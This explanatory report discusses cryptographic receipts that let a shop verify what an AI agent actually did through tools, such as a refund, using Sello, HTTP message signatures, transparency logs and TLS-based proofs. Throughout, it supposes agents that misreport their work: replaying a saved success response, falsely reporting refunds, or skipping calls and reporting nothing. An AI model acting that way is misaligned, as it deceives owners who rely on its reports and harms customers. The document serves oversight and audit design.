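Only the service that receives the call is a counterparty from the start. In Sello, a protocol Figuera proposed in May 2026, this service signs the receipt with its own key. Signet, a project for signing agents' tool calls, has also included a signature from the tool's server. Figuera's comparison table marks Signet as lacking this feature, which doesn't match his own description of the project.

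| Who signs | Example | What a valid signature tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime, with a shared-secret code | Basu's tool receipts | Nothing, because an outsider can't check the code without a key that would also allow forgery |
| Proxy | Acta | Whoever runs the proxy recorded this decision |
| Agent and caller | XAIP | The agent reported this result and the caller accepted the record |
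| Service | Sello | The service stated that it received this call and gave this result |

### Tying a response to its request

If a processor signs only the response "refund succeeded", an agent could save it and present it again as evidence of refunds it never made. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the request as well.

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024 also known as RFC 9421, provides a general way to do this. The server lists the parts of the exchange that it wants to protect, writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result. For a refund through a fictional processor, the text to sign might be:

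```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:[hash of the response]:
"@method";req: POST
"@target-uri";req: https://api.pay.example/refunds
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:[hash of the request]:
"@signature-params": [list of the parts above];created=1777906800;keyid="pay-2026"
```

The label "req" marks the parts that come from the request. If the agent asked for a refund of $14.20 and later shows the shop a request for $142, the hash won't match. The signature is sent with the response but doesn't include the request, so the shop needs the original text of both the request and the response.

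The shop also has to check what the signature covers. The standard lets each application choose, and a server that signs the status code but leaves out the content hash hasn't signed the refund details in the response body. The standard also allows shared-secret codes, which wouldn't convince a customer. And a signed response can be as vague as an unsigned one. If SendGrid signed its "202 Accepted", the shop would have strong evidence that the email was queued, but not that it was delivered.

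A client can ask a server to sign its response by sending an Accept-Signature header, but the server doesn't have to comply. Anyone checking the signature needs the server's public key. The draft *Signature-Keys* (2026) describes several ways to supply it, including certificates and keys at a web address. Farley warns against trusting a key that comes inside the receipt, since a forger can sign a fake receipt and include the matching key.

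Some agent protocols already use the standard. UCP's *Message Signatures* applies it to shopping messages, to protect them against impersonation, tampering and replay.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the most common standard for connecting agents to tools. The project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If MCP required signed results, receipts from services could spread quickly.

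The Model Context Protocol doesn't yet provide signed tool results. Its *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July release, lists no signed results or receipts. The release encourages servers to identify themselves in every result, but the identification is plain text that anyone handling the result could alter.

The release also changes what happens if the connection breaks while a server is responding. The agent's software can no longer resume the response and has to send the request again with a new ID. This is harmless for a search, but repeating a refund request could issue a second refund if the first went through. The refund tool therefore needs its own protection against duplicates, such as an idempotency key. The change also makes outside evidence more useful, so the shop should check the processor's list of refunds.

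The August roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) makes agent identity a priority. It includes work on DPoP, which lets a caller prove that it holds the key tied to its access token. This protects the server from impostors but gives the caller no evidence of what the server did. The roadmap doesn't mention signed responses. An earlier Model Context Protocol roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies run into, and the protocol's maintainers expected most work of that kind to become optional extensions.

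Even a signed result might not show what the model received. An MCP tool can return the same output in more than one form, and the tool's developer doesn't know which form the agent's software will pass to the model. The August roadmap includes work to fix this. Until then, a service could sign an accurate record while the model receives a badly worded summary of it.

Outside developers have proposed additions to MCP. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps each message in a signed envelope without changing the core protocol. Like Acta and XAIP, it is a draft by an individual. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, so publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

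### A refund through Sello

Sello does more than sign a response. It also delivers the receipt to the owner without sending it through the agent. For the $142 refund, it would work as follows:

1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one.
2. Whoever issues the agent's access token puts the shop's public key in the token and signs it. The token can also list the public logs where receipts should go.
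3. The agent presents the token to the processor and asks for the refund.
4. The processor checks the token's signature, issues the refund and writes a receipt.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key, then signs the encrypted text with its own private key.
6. It sends the signed receipt to a log, which returns a proof that the receipt is there.

The agent can't substitute its own encryption key without invalidating the token's signature. But an operator that issues the token could put in its own key, so the shop should issue the token itself or get it from the processor.

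The encrypted part of the receipt contains:

| Field | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier derived from the token |
| Action | The type of call |
| Input | Hash of the refund request |
| Output | Hash of the processor's response |
| Status | "success", "error" or "denied" |
| Time | The processor's own time for the action |
| Extra fields | Anything else the processor chooses to add |

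The refund amount isn't a standard field in the signed response. Unless the processor adds it, the shop needs the original request to confirm the amount. It can accept a copy even from an operator it distrusts, provided the copy's hash matches the one in the signed response. If the operator refuses to provide the request, the shop can tell that some call succeeded but can't confirm that it was a refund of $142.

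### The log and the owner's checks

The log is a *transparency log*, a public, append-only list in which later changes to an entry can be detected. It computes a hash of every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Independent witnesses sign each new root, which makes it hard for the log's operator to alter past entries undetected. A log of a million receipts can prove that it includes a particular one by supplying only about 20 hashes.

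The shop can look up its receipts whenever it likes. Its software does the following:

1. Compute the hash of the token and ask each log for receipts with that hash.
2. Check that each receipt names the log it came from.
3. Check the proof that the receipt is in the log, using the root that the witnesses signed.
4. Find the processor's public key in a registry and check the signature.
5. Decrypt the receipt and read it.

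The agent and the operator have no part in this, and neither can forge a receipt without the processor's private key. But the shop finds only the receipts for tokens it knows about. If the operator has a different credential for the same Stripe account, it could use that one to issue refunds, and the shop's search would miss them. The processor's own list of refunds would include them.

### What the receipts cost

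A Sello receipt is 467 bytes. In Figuera's tests on a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. The shop could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These figures exclude network time and any wait for a real log. A service can answer the agent before sending the receipt, so customers needn't notice a delay. But a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

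The overhead is also larger for a service that handles many calls. At 1,000 calls a second, creating receipts would take up nearly half of one processor core, and the log would grow by about 40 gigabytes a day from that service alone.

### Dishonest services and incomplete searches

If the processor colludes with the operator, it can sign a false receipt, and Sello can't detect this from one receipt alone. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services that took part in the same action. A refund may have no other receipts, but the customer's bank would have its own record.

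A service can also *replay* an old event by signing a new receipt for it. Figuera handles this by counting receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action and hashes and the same time to the nearest second. A dishonest service can get around this by changing the time. The rule can also merge two real events. If a tool answers every request with "OK", two identical calls in the same second would count as one. Two refunds would normally be counted separately, because their different reference numbers would produce different output hashes.

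Search results may be incomplete as well. A log can prove that a receipt is present, but in Sello's first version it can't prove that it has returned every matching receipt. If it returns only 10 of 20 matching receipts, all 10 still pass the checks. The omission may be accidental. Sigstore's Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index the token hash, so a search needs extra software that could miss entries. The shop could download the whole log and search it, or ask services to send each receipt to several logs.

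The biggest limit is that no service issues these receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero when he published the protocol.

### A logged call without a receipt

Figuera suggests comparing Sello receipts with the agent's own log. If the log contains a call that no receipt supports, he writes, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. But this leaves out some ordinary explanations:

- The request got lost on the way, and the agent honestly recorded sending it.
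- The service doesn't issue receipts, or its receipt system failed.
- The receipt is in a log that the shop didn't search.
- The log or its index failed to return the receipt.
- The service hasn't sent the receipt to the log yet.

A missing receipt is more suspicious the more often real calls produce one that the shop can find. Suppose an agent logs 1,000 calls, of which 20 never reached the service. The other figures below are also assumed.

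| Share of real calls with a receipt the shop can find | Real calls without one | Chance that a call without a receipt never reached the service |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 67% |
| 90% | 98 | 17% |
| 0%, because the service issues none | 980 | 2% |

No service issues signed receipts, so every service is in the last row, and the shop can learn nothing from a missing receipt. Even in the first row, a third of the calls without receipts were real. The 20 that never arrived include lost requests as well as invented ones, so the chance that the agent lied is less than two thirds.

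The shop can narrow down why the refund receipt is missing. If it finds receipts for other calls to the same processor that day, the processor was issuing them and the search was working, at least some of the time. Figuera also proposes that certain services publish a "heartbeat" receipt at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls them. If the shop found the heartbeats but not the refund receipt, an outage would be less likely. After that, the shop should ask the processor directly, as an auditor would when a confirmation letter goes unanswered.

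An agent can also avoid creating receipts by not calling the service, or by using one that doesn't issue them. If the agent also reports nothing, comparing its reports with the receipts won't show the shop that anything is missing.

### Why a service would sign

Figuera expects services to adopt receipts only if regulation, payment terms or customers' trust gives them a reason.

Regulation looks weaker than he suggests. He points to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, which must be stored for six months. Those duties fall on the companies that provide or use the AI system, not on a payment processor that the system calls. The Act therefore doesn't require receipts from counterparties, though a law could. An agent that handles returns for a boot shop probably isn't high-risk either.

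A card network or an agent marketplace could speed up the adoption of signed receipts by paying only those sellers that return them. AP2 moves in this direction by making receipts part of the purchase. Such payment terms would be harder to impose on an email provider or a booking site when no payment passes through the agent.

A receipt is more valuable to customers if they can use it immediately. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), an anonymous proposal, describes a checkpoint that blocks an action unless the agent presents a recent signed receipt for an earlier one. The shop's returns system could refuse to close order 5512 until it received the processor's signed receipt for the refund. It would then catch a false report of a successful refund immediately, rather than after the customer complained. Each receipt includes a *nonce*, a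 number that works only once, so the agent couldn't use the same receipt to close two orders.

Customers may still not pay extra for signed responses if they have a good alternative. A shop that can log in to Stripe and list its refunds gains little from a signature unless it has to convince someone else. Signed receipts are more useful to people who have no account with the service, or who expect a dispute.

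Services also have reasons to refuse to sign. Generating a signature takes little computation, but the service has to guard the key, replace it safely and handle receipts that fail to reach the log. A signed "success" is lasting evidence against the service if it made a mistake. Sello leaves the signer's key identifier unencrypted, so competitors could count a processor's receipts in the public log and estimate its business volume.

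A service that worries about disputes has more reason to want signed requests than to sign its own responses. If the agent signs "refund $142 on order 5512", the payment processor can later show what the agent asked for, which the processor's own signature on the response can't prove. This may help explain why MCP's developers are working on agent identity before receipts for agents' owners.

### Proof from an ordinary web session

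A shop may need evidence from a service that doesn't sign its responses. Suppose the customer says the $142 never arrived and offers a screenshot of a bank statement. The shop can't tell whether the customer edited it, and the bank won't discuss the account with the shop.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a system that researchers at Cornell published in 2020, can help show what a tool or API returned. Both use TLS, which encrypts connections to web addresses that start with "https".

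A saved copy of an ordinary TLS session wouldn't convince the shop. The bank's server proves its identity at the start of the session, but after that, the server and the customer's computer authenticate their messages with keys they both know. The customer could use those keys to fake a reply, just as anyone with a webhook secret can forge a webhook.

TLSNotary and DECO prevent this by splitting the customer's side of the keys with a verifier:

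1. The customer's computer and the verifier open the session with the bank together. Each holds only part of the key material, and the bank sees a normal visitor.
2. They jointly prepare the customer's encrypted request. The verifier doesn't learn the password.
3. The bank sends its encrypted reply, and the customer's computer commits to it, which means that it can't swap in another one later.
4. Only then does the verifier release its part of the key, which is too late for a forgery.
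5. The customer reveals selected parts of the reply, or proves a fact about it without revealing the rest.

If the shop acts as the verifier, it has to trust only its own software, the cryptography and the system of certificates that identifies the bank's website. If a separate notary is the verifier, it can sign a statement that the customer shows to several people. They all have to trust the notary, because a customer and a notary who colluded could invent the whole session.

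The bank doesn't have to cooperate, but this also means it hasn't signed anything. The proof shows that the bank's server sent certain data in that session. The shop still has to check that the account is the one that received the refund and that the page covers the right dates. If the refund went through as a reversal, a customer could honestly prove that no credit of $142 appears.

These proofs take far more time and data than a signature. The joint encryption can take seconds and many megabytes of traffic, even for a short page. For a $142 refund, it may be simpler to watch the customer log in over a video call. The method makes more sense if many customers have to prove similar facts, or if they want to keep the rest of their statement private.

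An operator could use the same method to prove what it saw in an account the shop can't open. The shop would learn what the service displayed, but not what the operator left out.

### Receipts that have to last for years

A refund dispute usually ends within months, but a dispute over a contract or a tax return may start years later. By then, the receipt's signature may be harder to check or easier to forge.

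The simplest problem, which xkumakichi acknowledges, is that a genuine XAIP receipt can become impossible to verify once the signer removes an old key. Under XAIP, verifiers look up the signer's current keys, and the receipts don't record which key made the signature. As with x402 receipts, the owner should save the public key with the receipt, along with evidence of whose key it was.

A thief may also steal the key and sign backdated receipts. Sello therefore relies on the time the log added the receipt, not the time the signer wrote in it. Suppose a thief steals the processor's key on June 1 and the processor revokes it from June 10. A forged receipt dated May 4 that reaches the log on June 12 fails the check, while a genuine receipt logged in May still passes. Forgeries that reach the log between June 1 and June 10 also pass, so the processor has to notice the theft quickly.

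The signature method can also weaken. If someone finds a way to work out private keys from public ones, every signature made with that method becomes doubtful, including genuine ones. To rely on an old receipt after that, the shop needs evidence that the receipt existed before anyone could have forged it.

An independent timestamp can provide this, but its signature can also weaken, so the shop has to add a new timestamp in time, using a stronger method. The new timestamp covers both the receipt and the old timestamp. If the hash method is also weakening, the new timestamp needs a fresh hash of the original files.

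Suppose a processor signs a receipt in 2026, someone breaks its signature method in 2029, and a dispute starts in 2031:

| What the shop has in 2031 | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Only the receipt | Little, since anyone could have forged it after 2029 |
| The receipt and a 2026 timestamp made with the same method | Little, since a forger could have made both |
| The receipt, the 2026 timestamp, and a 2028 timestamp over both made with a method that is still secure | The receipt existed in 2028, before the break |

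The renewal has to come before the break, but the shop may not learn of a break when it happens. For example, in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms that they have not named. An outsider can't tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect Ed25519, the method that Sello, XAIP and most Acta receipts use. The announcement is a good reason to add a post-quantum timestamp to any receipt that somebody may need in ten years, though it doesn't justify rejecting a receipt today.

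New receipts can use a post-quantum signature from the start. Farley recommends one such scheme, ML-DSA-65, for new Acta systems, while the current versions of Sello and XAIP specify only Ed25519. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so switching would increase a Sello receipt from 467 bytes to about 3,700.

Renewing signatures doesn't keep the receipt's contents secret. Sello's encryption isn't post-quantum either, and its receipts stay in a public log where anyone can copy them. If someone breaks the encryption in 2040, they could read receipts from 2026, and the shop couldn't delete them. The standard fields give the request and response only as hashes, but a reader could guess a simple request and check it against the hash. Services should think carefully before adding names or amounts to the extra fields, even though an amount would make the receipt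 more useful to the shop.
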